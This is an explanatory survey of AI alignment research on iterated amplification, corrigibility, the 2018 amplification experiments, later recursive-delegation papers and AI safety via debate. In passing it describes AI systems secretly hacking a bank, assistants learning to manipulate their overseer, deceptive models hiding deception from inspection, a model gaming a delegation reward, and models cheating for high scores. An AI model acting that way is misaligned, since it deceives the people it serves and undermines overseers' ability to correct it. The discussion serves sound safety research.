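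According to Anthony and colleagues, the apprentice's pace of improvement depends on how much better the expert is than the current apprentice and how closely the next apprentice matches the expert. The expert's lead limits how much the apprentice can gain in a round, which for Christiano's purposes serves as a built-in control on how fast the agent improves. An agent that learns from rewards, as in ALBA, might become better than its overseer, but one that only copies its overseer's answers has no obvious way to give better ones.

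### Cotra's assistant

Cotra's summary of March 2018 put the scheme in a simpler form. A human, H, trains a first assistant, A[0], to do a personal assistant's job about as well as H would. H then does the job with the help of many copies of A[0]. One finds a time for the client's weekly meeting, another orders lunch and another balances the budget, while H puts the results together. This team is Amplify(H, A[0]), and the developers train A[1] to produce quickly what the team produces slowly. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Armstrong condensed the loop into one line:

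A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

One reader of Cotra's summary worked out a simple case in which A[0] is a rock and each team consists of H and two copies of the latest assistant. A[1] then imitates one person, A[2] imitates three, and A[n] imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which would be about a billion by the thirtieth round.

Cotra listed three conditions for the scheme to work. Distillation must preserve alignment, amplification must preserve it too, and at least some people must be able to keep improving their results without limit by delegating to assistants. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's search, Cotra's amplification follows no fixed procedure, because H decides how to divide the work in every round.

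ALBA limited each step with a throttle that the developers could adjust. Cotra replaced this with a limit that comes from the training method. Distillation had to use "narrow" methods, such as imitation or frequent feedback on individual choices, which Cotra hoped would introduce no new behaviour. The reader who worked out the case of the rock thought the scheme was safe if A[n+1] copies the team but unsafe if the team only scores A[n+1], and asked for separate names for the two designs.

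### A loop without a winner

Training corrects AlphaGo Zero's errors because the rules of Go determine who has won a finished game. Suppose the network overrates a certain corner move. Losses after that move will lower v for the resulting positions, the search will choose the move less often, and p will shift to match the search. One of the two copies of the program wins even when both play badly, so the result still carries some information.

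No such rule settles which of two transit designs is better. OpenAI describes iterated amplification as a method for settings with no prior training signal. When a reader of his post pointed out the difference, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general, and said this was part of the motivation for his experiments. Another reader suggested that amplification is also grounded, since at some point people have to answer questions without help. But these answers are also human judgments, and nothing outside the loop shows whether they are right.

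Christiano did not want to carry over AlphaGo Zero's tree search. Using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, because it would find whatever actions scored best, including any that the goal's designers had failed to rule out. He hoped that if a policy already wanted, in some sense, to be aligned, letting it "think longer" might make it both smarter and more aligned.

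### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility*, a post of 10 June 2017, Christiano explained that he expected the AI to stay *corrigible* through all these rounds. By this he meant that it would help its users find out whether they had built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it was doing and keep control of their resources. Other researchers had often used the word more narrowly, for behaviour such as obeying an off switch. Christiano decided that he should have argued that amplification preserves corrigibility when he wrote about it preserving good intentions.

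His reason was that a corrigible AI might help correct its own flaws. Suppose an AI wrongly believes that its user cares only about cheap travel, when the user also cares about comfort. If the AI pursues what it believes the user wants, it will design a successor that also looks only for cheap travel. A corrigible AI with the same mistaken belief knows that the user would want the mistake fixed, so it designs a successor that is better at finding out what the user wants. Christiano called the range of AIs that improve in this way a "broad basin of attraction". Developers would only have to build a first AI within that range, and the AIs would then correct the remaining flaws as they designed their successors.

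He compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam. The difference matters over many rounds of training. Suppose, for illustration, that each round moves an AI's values 1 unit further from what its users want, and that the edge of the basin is 10 units away. Without correction, the AI reaches the edge after ten rounds. If each round also halves the error from earlier rounds, the total approaches 2 units and never exceeds it. But a single round that adds 12 units still takes the AI out of the basin. Christiano made the same exception, writing that the systems will stay on the right path as long as they don't jump to a completely different part of the landscape.

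The type of corrigibility also matters. An AI might accept correction only because this serves its own long-term goals, which are almost the same as its user's. Christiano considered that fragile because a slight difference between the goals could turn the two into adversaries. He preferred an act-based agent, which turns itself off because its user wants it off now. He thought predicting whether a user would object to being misled is easy compared with devising a way to mislead them, and should get easier as AI improves.

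Yudkowsky feared that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways once it became more intelligent and could reconsider the same principle. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a principle it reasons about. He conceded that an AI trained to be corrigible may not learn corrigibility reliably, and that corrigibility itself does not protect against this failure.

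Christiano gave about even odds that people could define a clean concept of corrigibility in advance. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) tries this for one part of corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept changes to its goals. The method scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected every update, so the AI gains nothing by actually resisting one. It worked in small simulated worlds and, through prompts, in language models. Christiano's definition is much broader and also requires the AI to keep its users informed and in control.

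### Dai: corrigibility in small pieces

In April 2018, Wei Dai doubted that corrigibility could survive the splitting of tasks that amplification requires. Dai thought that being helpful relies on intuition as much as translation does, so an overseer who sees only two words at a time would lose the ability to do either. A person interprets a request using a whole picture of who is asking and why, then has to balance it against that user's morals and need to stay in control. Overseers who saw only fragments would take requests too literally without noticing. A strongly amplified system could perhaps learn about helpfulness by questioning other people, but Dai saw the same problem there. Long questions might corrupt the people answering, and the system would then learn their corrupted ideas, while short questions would not bring out everything it needed to know.

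In one of Dai's examples, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI hacks into a bank without being detected, unaware that the user would think this wrong. Christiano replied that this was a failure of competence, and not serious enough to take the AI out of the basin. It would have been a failure of corrigibility if the AI had avoided detection *because* it knew the user would correct it.

Even choosing the right subquestions was difficult. Christiano had warned against splitting a task into "What does the user want?" and "What behaviour is best according to those values?", because the second question could lead the AI to pursue its guess about the user's values by any means, including stopping the user from correcting the guess. He recommended asking what one *should* do given that guess, which leaves room to check with the user. Neither Dai nor William Saunders had understood the original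 example that way. Christiano admitted that he did not know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible, which is a serious gap in a scheme that depends on overseers teaching corrigibility by example.

### Yudkowsky: which version of the scheme?

That spring, Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, with a deadline of 20 April. Yudkowsky had already written his objections on 16 March, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published them with Christiano's replies inserted in the text.

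Yudkowsky's general complaint was that the scheme had too many free variables. Christiano could answer each objection by adjusting one part of the plan, but the adjustment seemed to make another problem worse. Yudkowsky could not find one set of choices that worked throughout:

| Choice | What it helps with | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated people think for months | They can understand difficult subjects | Collecting enough examples of their work to train on |
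| They think for one day | Examples are easier to collect | Nobody has time to understand the whole task |
| The AI imitates people almost perfectly | Its work has no hidden harmful features | The AI must already be extremely powerful |
| The AI imitates them loosely | A weaker AI is enough | The imitation may not be aligned |

Christiano agreed that these difficulties were real and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, but not with his account of Christiano's current views. He said the third row did not describe his plan, because he did not think perfect imitation was plausible.

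### A bureaucracy in which nobody understands the product

Yudkowsky's main objection was that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He drew on the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person in a room follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without knowing any Chinese. If the whole room understands Chinese but the person doesn't, he can't use the room's understanding to order the food he likes. Yudkowsky used the term "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" for a system Christiano had once described, in which people work for a single day, pass messages to one another and never see the whole picture.

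Yudkowsky's test case was *Hessian-free optimisation*, a method for training neural networks. The Hessian is a table showing how the slope of the error in each weight changes as any weight changes. For a network with a million weights it has a trillion entries, and the method uses the information in the table without writing it out. He chose it because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use the idea in engineering. His workers start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn no more than algebra by evening. If a large enough group of them invented the method, he thought, they would have to be carrying out the steps of a more intelligent program that none of them understood. Their good intentions would then be useless, because they could not tell whether the program was using the method for good or evil.

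Christiano had used the example of a relativity textbook to raise the same doubt about what such a group can achieve. Yudkowsky added that the group loses its alignment at the same point. The workers might instead run a search together for whatever earned their approval. He expected a search much smarter than the workers to find ways of manipulating them.

Christiano replied that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures, not simply from combining parts. His aim was to build weak agents free of harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents can carry out misaligned optimisation, and that amplification fails if that is the only way to become more capable. He thought the dispute was about whether people can split up difficult thinking, and he wanted to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results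 and test them. His reply makes the claim more precise but doesn't establish it, since he gave no rule for telling which ways of combining agents add no harmful optimisation.

### Two readings of AlphaGo

Yudkowsky also thought AlphaGo was the wrong model. People understand tree search and know that longer searches give better moves. The network learns some of what a search discovers, so the next search works as if it were deeper. In his view, this system's alignment comes from the exact formula used at the end of the search to determine who won.

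He contrasted it with a network that refines its choice of move by running repeatedly on its own output, so that its moves are somewhat better after 100 steps than after one. A naive engineer might train a second network to produce the result of 100 steps directly, run that one for longer, and expect each new network trained this way to be better. But if the original network's choices stop improving after a while, each successor will only reach the same mistakes sooner, because the procedure never uses the results of games to correct them.

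Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't consider this a strong objection because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even if each had only a short time. So he and Yudkowsky largely agreed on how AlphaGo differs from amplification. Christiano's scheme relies on human reflection to do what the rules do in Go, and AlphaGo Zero's success is no evidence about whether human reflection can do this.

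### How good does the imitation have to be?

Yudkowsky was most interested in the idea of copying people exactly. Ordinary training can reward a program for solving a Rubik's cube, but it has trouble ruling out one that also uses the computer's memory chips to send mobile-phone signals. He called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. It is much easier to check that a program does X than that it does nothing else. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because its work would have only the properties of the person's own work.

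Yudkowsky argued that copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A program that imitates the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku well enough to fool a scholar is harder to build than one that beats him. An AI able to imitate a person for a whole day would therefore probably be more intelligent than the person. Developers would have to control a dangerous AI before they could use the scheme meant to make AI safe.

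Christiano said he had never planned to rely on perfect imitation. He wanted a smarter overseer with insight into how the weaker agent reached its answer, which is the problem of informed oversight, and techniques for finding inputs on which the agent behaves badly, to improve its reliability. Imperfect copies might make many mistakes, as long as they were not optimising for anything harmful. He wrote that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

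They had earlier discussed training a million different predictors, hoping that at least one would imitate people faithfully, and eliminating the others by testing them against real people. Yudkowsky calculated how much testing this might take. Suppose a bad predictor gives harmful messages one millionth of its total probability. Each genuine message then gets 0.999999 times the probability it should, and each test against a real person lowers the predictor's odds of being the honest one by that factor. A million tests reduce the odds to about 37 per cent of their starting value, and seven million to about a thousandth. If each test takes one person a day, seven million tests take 19,000 years of work. Christiano answered that a cleverer procedure could probably manage with a small, fixed number of samples for each bad predictor, but that he had become pessimistic about large collections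 of predictors anyway. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold one would almost certainly be fatal.

Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could not produce a powerful aligned AI unless its builders already had one. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano answered that most of these difficulties would also arise in any other approach to alignment, and that he was making steady progress on them.

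### Armstrong: the king and his ministers

Armstrong began his March 2018 critique by raising the same objection to the new loop that he had raised to ALBA. He argued that distillation may well keep A[n+1] aligned on the tasks A[n] already does, but that A[n+1] will also get harder tasks and more options.

He compared H's position after many rounds to that of a king whose ministers see everything. H can no longer understand the problem unaided, so copies of A[n] summarise the facts and predict the results of each policy. They can lead H to almost any decision through their choice of words, without lying. A bias they all share is enough to cause this, even if they don't conspire.

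Armstrong also described how manipulation could arise without anyone intending it. Suppose H asks 100 copies of A[n] for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan H likes. The developers train A[n+1] to imitate this process, so it learns to produce whatever wins H over fastest. After a few more rounds, the assistants are experts at persuading H, and H has only those assistants to help find the problem. A person in the loop who distrusts the overseers at a later stage might also use the current assistants to slant what those overseers hear, and distillation would copy the slant.

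Dai replied that Cotra's summary had left out corrigibility, which was central to how Christiano expected the scheme to work. Helpers who try to keep H informed and in control would make better ministers. But the example of the 100 plans shows how H's own habits could gradually train them to stop trying, and Armstrong said his repeated attempts to make a strong form of corrigibility work had failed. Armstrong was least sure of his last argument, that anyone who solved all these problems could build a safe AI directly and would not need the loop. He saw more promise in running the loop for perhaps ten rounds and having the resulting system help people work on alignment.

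### Small steps, fast progress and jumps

AlphaGo Zero improved at Go gradually but quickly. It played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, at 25,000 games per round, which makes about 196 rounds, or one every 22 minutes. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, report that each round improved the program slightly. After 36 hours, it surpassed the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Two months later, DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reported that a more general program had started from random play and reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

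A human overseer could not have kept up. In Cotra's description, the human, H, takes part in every round, and even at one day per round, 196 rounds would take more than six months.

AlphaGo Zero's design didn't limit the size of each step, either. It set only a minimum, because a new network had to win more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the old one to replace it, a lead of about 35 Elo points. In Hex, using a network to guide the search for the first time added about 600 points at once. AlphaGo Zero's overall rating rose smoothly, but its skills developed unevenly. Human beginners soon learn to read ladders, long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training.

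A sudden jump in strength would have done no harm in Go, because the 400 games would have revealed it and the rules would still have decided who won. In IDA, the team of H and A[n] has to judge A[n+1]. If A[n+1] is much stronger than the team, the team's approval means little, and developers have no other score to check. If Yudkowsky is right about imitation, the largest jump comes at the start, because an AI that can imitate H for a day is already more capable than H. Small steps afterwards would not help, since each round relies on the alignment of the one before. Christiano's answer requires both a first assistant clearly weaker than H and small steps after that.

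Yudkowsky's objection about aligned parts applies even if the system improves only in tiny steps. The system may at some point start using an idea that no worker inside it understands, and slower improvement doesn't give the workers more time to learn it, because each lasts only a day.

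## The October 2018 amplification experiments

Christiano had no experimental results when he defended amplification against Yudkowsky and Armstrong in early 2018. In October, he and his colleagues published the first, from five small puzzles about permutations, graphs and functions. They tested whether a network could learn to answer hard questions without seeing correct answers to them, using only answers it had helped to piece together. The network did so on all five puzzles, and learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers.

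### Four processes at once

X is the network being trained, and H is an expert who knows how to split a question into easier ones. In the *amplified system*, H works on a question with the help of several copies of X. H asks the copies one subquestion at a time, then answers the original question after a fixed number of replies.

Cotra described a series of assistants, each trained on the work of a team built from the one before. The experiments use a single X, which keeps learning while four processes run side by side:

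1. H answers randomly chosen questions with X's help, and the program records every subquestion, reply and final answer.
2. A second network, H′, learns from these records to predict what H will do next.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The program saves each question with its final answer.
4. X learns to give those final answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

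H′ is used to save the expert's time. It only has to learn how to split hard questions and combine X's replies, which takes far fewer examples than X needs to learn how to answer the questions. But H′ has to keep learning throughout the run because X's replies change. Early in training, they are mostly nonsense, and H often has to answer "?" because they are inconsistent or inconclusive.

At first X answers at random, so the amplified system can answer only the few simple questions H can answer alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those too.

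### One question worked through

A permutation σ rearranges a set of items. Suppose there are eight items, and σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 3, 3 to 8, 8 to 5, and 5 back to 1. σᵏ(x) is the item reached from x after k moves. H can look up any single move and always gets the right answer. For longer journeys, H uses two rules:

- σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))
- σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find σ¹³(1), H uses the second rule with k = 6, which gives σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(1))). Each σ⁶ splits into two uses of σ³, and each σ³ takes three look-ups:

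- σ³(1): 1 → 4 → 6 → 2
- σ³(2): 2 → 7 → 3 → 8, so σ⁶(1) = 8
- σ³(8): 8 → 5 → 1 → 4
- σ³(4): 4 → 6 → 2 → 7, so σ⁶(8) = 7
- σ(7) = 3, so σ¹³(1) = 3

This takes 13 look-ups, the same number as following σ one step at a time. In training, however, the amplified system goes only one level down. It queries X for σ⁶(1) and gets 8, queries X for σ⁶(8) and gets 7, then looks up σ(7) and returns 3. X then trains on the question σ¹³(1) with the answer 3. X can supply the two values of σ⁶ only because it has already learned σ⁶ from σ³, and σ³ from look-ups alone. Once X can compute σ¹³, the amplified system can compute σ²⁶ and σ²⁷. The puzzle includes powers up to σ⁶³.

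The finished X answers in one step, without using this tree. Christiano and colleagues point out that it may solve the puzzle in a completely different way from H. That makes the method more widely useful, since splitting a problem is often an inefficient way to solve it. It also means that someone who has checked every rule H uses still doesn't know how X gets its answers.

### The puzzles and what they cost

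| Puzzle | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k moves? | Halves k | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables? | Evaluates the two variables it depends on | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fills the first blank with 0, then with 1, and adds the results | 10,000 |
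| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another along one-way links? | Finds the first step, then asks for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group of linked points containing x? | Finds a point on the way to the labelled one and asks about that | 20,000 |

The shortest-path puzzle shows that the amplified system needs little help from X. To find a good first step, H compares a step that X suggests with another, which is sometimes a random neighbour of the starting point. If both are real neighbours, H asks X how far each is from the destination and keeps the closer one. X's suggestions are useless at first, but a random neighbour is sometimes better, and X learns from the comparison.

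The size of each puzzle, such as the number of items in the permutation, starts at 8 and rises to 64. The program raises it whenever X correctly predicts at least 85 per cent of the amplified system's answers. This curriculum isn't part of amplification, since the comparison network, which trained on correct answers, also needed one to learn in a reasonable time. X could reach 85 per cent while sharing the amplified system's mistakes, because the threshold only measures agreement with that system. In these puzzles, the researchers could check X separately against the true answers.

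Amplification needed at most 24,000 calls to H, while the comparison network needed tens of millions of correct answers. If a person had played H and spent a minute on each call, 24,000 calls would have taken ten weeks of full-time work. At the same rate, 20 million correct answers would have taken about 167 years. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls, because imitating how a person splits questions might require a high-quality language model. They still expect learning to split a task to be easier than learning to do it.

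The method saves expert time but requires more computation. Producing one answer takes between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H′, and X trains on each answer about ten times, so producing the answers roughly doubles the computation per question. The researchers avoided a delay by generating the answers on a second machine. In 2017 Christiano had hoped for an overhead of about 20 per cent in ALBA. A doubling is well above that, but far below the tenfold slowdown he considered almost certainly fatal.

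### Why X trails the amplified system

X is always less accurate than the amplified system on the same questions, because it is learning to imitate that system. The amplified system is slightly less accurate on hard questions than X is on the next easier ones, because it needs several correct replies from X. Suppose X is right about σ⁶ 99 per cent of the time. The amplified system needs two such replies to answer a question about σ¹³, so it is right about 98 per cent of the time. If X learns to imitate it and reaches 97 per cent on σ¹³, the amplified system will be right about σ²⁶ only 94 per cent of the time.

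These are the compounding errors that threatened ALBA. They did not stop X from learning, partly because looking up a value always gives the right answer. The amplified system can square or cube a permutation without X's help, and its accuracy on those questions quickly approached 100 per cent. X could then copy reliable answers, which made the next level more reliable too. Whenever the program enlarged the puzzles, accuracy dropped and then recovered.

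### What the experiments left out

A short hand-written program took the place of the human, H. Christiano and colleagues state that the results give no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a network could learn to imitate them when the splitting is messy. OpenAI said using real people would have introduced complications, and it planned to use them later.

The researchers also chose only puzzles with known answers so that they could easily measure progress, although the method is meant for tasks where nobody can supply the answer. The known answers mattered within the training loop too, because every chain of subquestions ended in a look-up that was certain to be right.

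The puzzles in the experiments required no value judgments, but comparing two transit designs would. Christiano and colleagues sketch how H might split the comparison into usefulness, cost and risks, and then split cost into construction, maintenance and effects on the landscape. H must also decide how to weigh costs now against costs in thirty years, which depends partly on interest rates and partly on how much people care about the future. The researchers hoped that X would learn such value judgments from H while it learned to make good decisions.

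The designers also had to train X on every kind of subquestion it would receive. For permutations, they sampled small and large values of k equally often. In a realistic task, someone would have to anticipate the subquestions that people and AI systems might produce.

Finally, the experiments did not measure alignment. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divides the problem in two. *Outer alignment* concerns whether people would like a system that perfectly achieved what its training rewards. *Inner alignment* concerns whether training produces a system that is trying to achieve it. If X learns by imitation, outer alignment depends on whether HCH, the imagined unlimited tree of people, is aligned. For inner alignment, Hubinger suggests that a person helped by an earlier version of X could regularly inspect the current one for deception. The inspections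 would have to catch deception as soon as it appeared, because a deceptive model might start hiding it. The 2018 experiments could not test either part, because a network that follows permutations has no user to deceive.

### Books, letters and arithmetic, 2021–2024

A larger project at OpenAI, which Christiano helped to manage, used real people. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The novels averaged more than 100,000 words, but the model could read only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. A program therefore cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two summaries. Those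 working on the higher levels read only the summaries from below. The team estimated that collecting the same data from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

The team tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020, which people read in full before rating the summaries. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as human-written summaries sometimes did, but on average the model's summaries scored much lower than the human-written ones.

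Training on the upper levels was disappointing, since a model trained only on the opening passages of each book and one summary of them did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. Summaries of whole books also scored much lower than the individual steps, because errors built up from level to level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a proposal of marriage. People judging the next level would have had trouble noticing the error, because they compared each summary only with its input text, not with the book.

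This project used human judgment, which the 2018 experiments lacked, but left out other parts of the loop. A fixed program split the books, and the team never trained a model to summarise a book in one step. Doing so would have required a model that could read much longer texts, and would have saved little computation.

Other researchers tested that last step, distillation, without a human expert. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), a small model first learned to add numbers by writing out its working. They then trained it to give the results directly, which raised its accuracy without written working from 0 to 94.7 per cent.

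Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, ran one round of amplification and distillation on a much larger model, Llama-2-70B, without using any labeled answers. They had it work slowly, for example by rephrasing a question before answering it, or by judging a reply on several criteria separately and averaging the scores. They kept mostly the results that repeated attempts agreed on, and trained the model to produce them directly.

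| Task | Direct answers before training | Slow method | Direct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Judging replies (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

On the mathematics problems, the model did no better after training than before, although about 57 per cent of the answers it trained on were right. Yu and colleagues suggest that these problems need a different kind of reasoning from the other tasks. In the terms of Christiano's 2016 post, there may be no fast policy this network can learn that solves them without written steps. If so, amplification works but distillation fails, and the next round starts with a model no better than the last.

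### Delegation with outside checks, 2025–2026

Researchers have since trained models to do the splitting themselves. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained a single model to hand subtasks to copies of itself, which can hand parts of them to further copies. Each copy earns

success on its own task + λ × the share of its subtasks that succeed

where λ sets how strongly training encourages delegation. In one trial, the researchers rewarded the *number* of successful subtasks instead of the share. The model began launching large numbers of copies to do easy, unnecessary work, and its success rate on the real tasks collapsed.

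In two of their three main tests, the researchers set λ to zero, so each copy earned credit only for its own task. Delegation still helped a great deal. In a crafting game, a model that could delegate and was trained only on medium-difficulty tasks solved 88 per cent of hard ones. A model working alone solved 20 per cent, even though it had enough room to read everything it needed. On 50 web-research questions, delegation raised the success rate from 24 to 40 per cent but took about 18 times as long on the questions both models solved.

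These results support the idea that several copies of a model can do better than one. The model also worked out how to split up the tasks itself, whereas a hand-written program did this in 2018. But during training, a program or another language model decided whether each subtask had succeeded, and the main tasks had answers that the researchers could check. Amplification was supposed to work without such checks. The model also still delegates after training, so its answers remain slow.

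Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, tried to reduce this dependence. Before delegating a subtask, their model writes a weighted list of criteria for success. A copy of the model then does the subtask, and another copy scores the result against the list. Since the same network does all three, it could learn to write easy criteria and give itself high scores. To prevent this, the researchers had the model attempt the same subtask several times, used an outside check to identify the successful attempts, and rewarded criteria that ranked those attempts above the failures. On two benchmarks, the model scored 5.4 and 13.1 points higher than strong earlier systems of this kind. Without the extra training, the model's own criteria helped little and inconsistently. This is evidence that a model can take over much of its own supervision, but only after learning from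 externally verified cases.

Models can still improve when trained without correct answers. In *Better, Faster* (2026), models trained on their own most common answers improved by 6.14 per cent on average, slightly less than when they trained on the correct ones. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), two models learned to revise their answers and then to give improved answers directly. They gained over 10 per cent in total, but most of the gain came before the distillation step, and the method required knowing whether each answer was right. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, describes another variant, in which a team of specialised agents, such as a planner and a checker, produces examples for training a single model. These examples are more varied than those from a single agent, but the teams are expensive to run and the quality of their data can be fragile.

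In safety research, amplification is now one of several ways to extend human supervision. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), calls for reducing questions that are too hard to supervise to ones that people can probably supervise, for example by having two copies of a model point out each other's flaws. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes that experts judge tasks that don't split easily, each from their own field. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody knew which kinds of tasks could be usefully split, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists this as an open question.

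Christiano now leads the Alignment Research Center's work on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures in which he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. He thinks none of the available fixes is reliable yet.

### From a throttle to "modestly smarter"

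ALBA kept each learner less capable than its overseer by training separate generations and limiting each one with a throttle. The 2018 method has no throttle and trains a single X from start to finish. X's helpers are almost the same network as X, averaged over roughly the last 1,000 batches of training because this seemed to make learning more stable. Christiano and colleagues write that the amplified system is always "modestly smarter" than X alone, but this is how they expect training to go, and no setting enforces it.

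Learning by imitation holds X back. In 2017 Christiano had found no straightforward way to keep a single, continuously trained agent from improving too quickly, and imitation partly solves that problem. But he and his co-authors suspected that many important applications would instead use the amplified system to score X's work. If X trains on those scores, it can become more capable than the system scoring it, as in ALBA without the throttle.

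Imitation does not reliably limit a model to the ability of what it imitates either. In the letter-joining task, the slow method was right 44.5 per cent of the time, and the model trained on its answers was right 98 per cent of the time. Discarding inconsistent answers had removed many of the mistakes, and the model could learn the rule from the rest. This was harmless, but in one round the model went from well behind the slow method to far ahead of it. Hubinger had expected that a model might surpass what it imitates by finding a more compact way to do the same work, and thought it would have to do so to be competitive.

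Without the throttle, the method depends mainly on the assumption that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. The gain can be small. Christiano and colleagues give the example of ten copies that together perform only 10 per cent better than one, which still gives X something to learn. If X absorbed the whole gain each time, 25 rounds would make it about eleven times as capable. But if X lost 10 per cent of the team's ability each time it learned to imitate the team, each round would multiply its ability by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and X would slowly get worse. Coordination therefore has to add more ability than distillation loses. It did in the five puzzles, but not in Yu and colleagues' mathematics test.

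This assumption covers less than ALBA's bootstrapping lemma, which held that a team built from an aligned system would be both more capable and aligned. On alignment, Christiano and colleagues say only that every copy of X is trained exclusively to solve the problem it receives, so the team has no office politics or conflicting interests to manage. The copies' training objective doesn't establish what a much more capable X would be trying to do.

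"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" makes no claim about takeoff. A laboratory could complete the training run in a week or over ten years. Either way, X would learn only while the amplified system could still do better than X alone.

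## AI safety via debate, May 2018

Amplification needs a person who can split a hard question into easier ones. While trying to understand amplification better, Irving, Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI found a way to leave most of this work to the AI. Their paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), proposed that two AI systems argue about the answer to a question in front of a human judge, who acts as the overseer. Each system looks for weak points in the other's case, so the judge doesn't have to know where to look.

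### The rules and the central claim

The simplest version of the game has five rules:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that said the most useful true things.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

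In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees no way to change the judge's mind and gives up. Neither lists everything there is to say about the two places. An agent that changes its answer to Hawaii halfway through loses, because it has conceded that its first answer was beaten.

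The judge therefore sees a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A beginner can't evaluate a professional's moves, but can watch two professionals finish the game and count the score. Similarly, the chief planner with two transit designs of a thousand pages each would not have to read either. If Alice's design relies on a bad assumption in the ninth appendix, Bob can quote it, and the planner has to judge only that assumption and Alice's defence of it.

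This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which is the paper's central claim. The three researchers hoped that, if the claim is true, both agents would be honest at a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that neither agent can improve on by changing only its own. They also hoped that ordinary training could find something close to an equilibrium, and that the resulting agents would be about as capable as agents trained without safeguards. They left the question of whether the claim holds in any particular setting to experiments.

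Developers need the debates only during training. Afterwards the system can give its answer without a debate. People also don't have to judge every training debate, because developers can train another model to predict the human verdicts. That model can be weaker than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

### From P to PSPACE

To work out what debate could achieve in theory, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, q. In the table, ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ∀y means "for every y".

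| Who speaks before H decides | What the verdict establishes | Class of problems | Similar kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Alice, then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Games with two turns |
| Both, for a number of turns that grows with q | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

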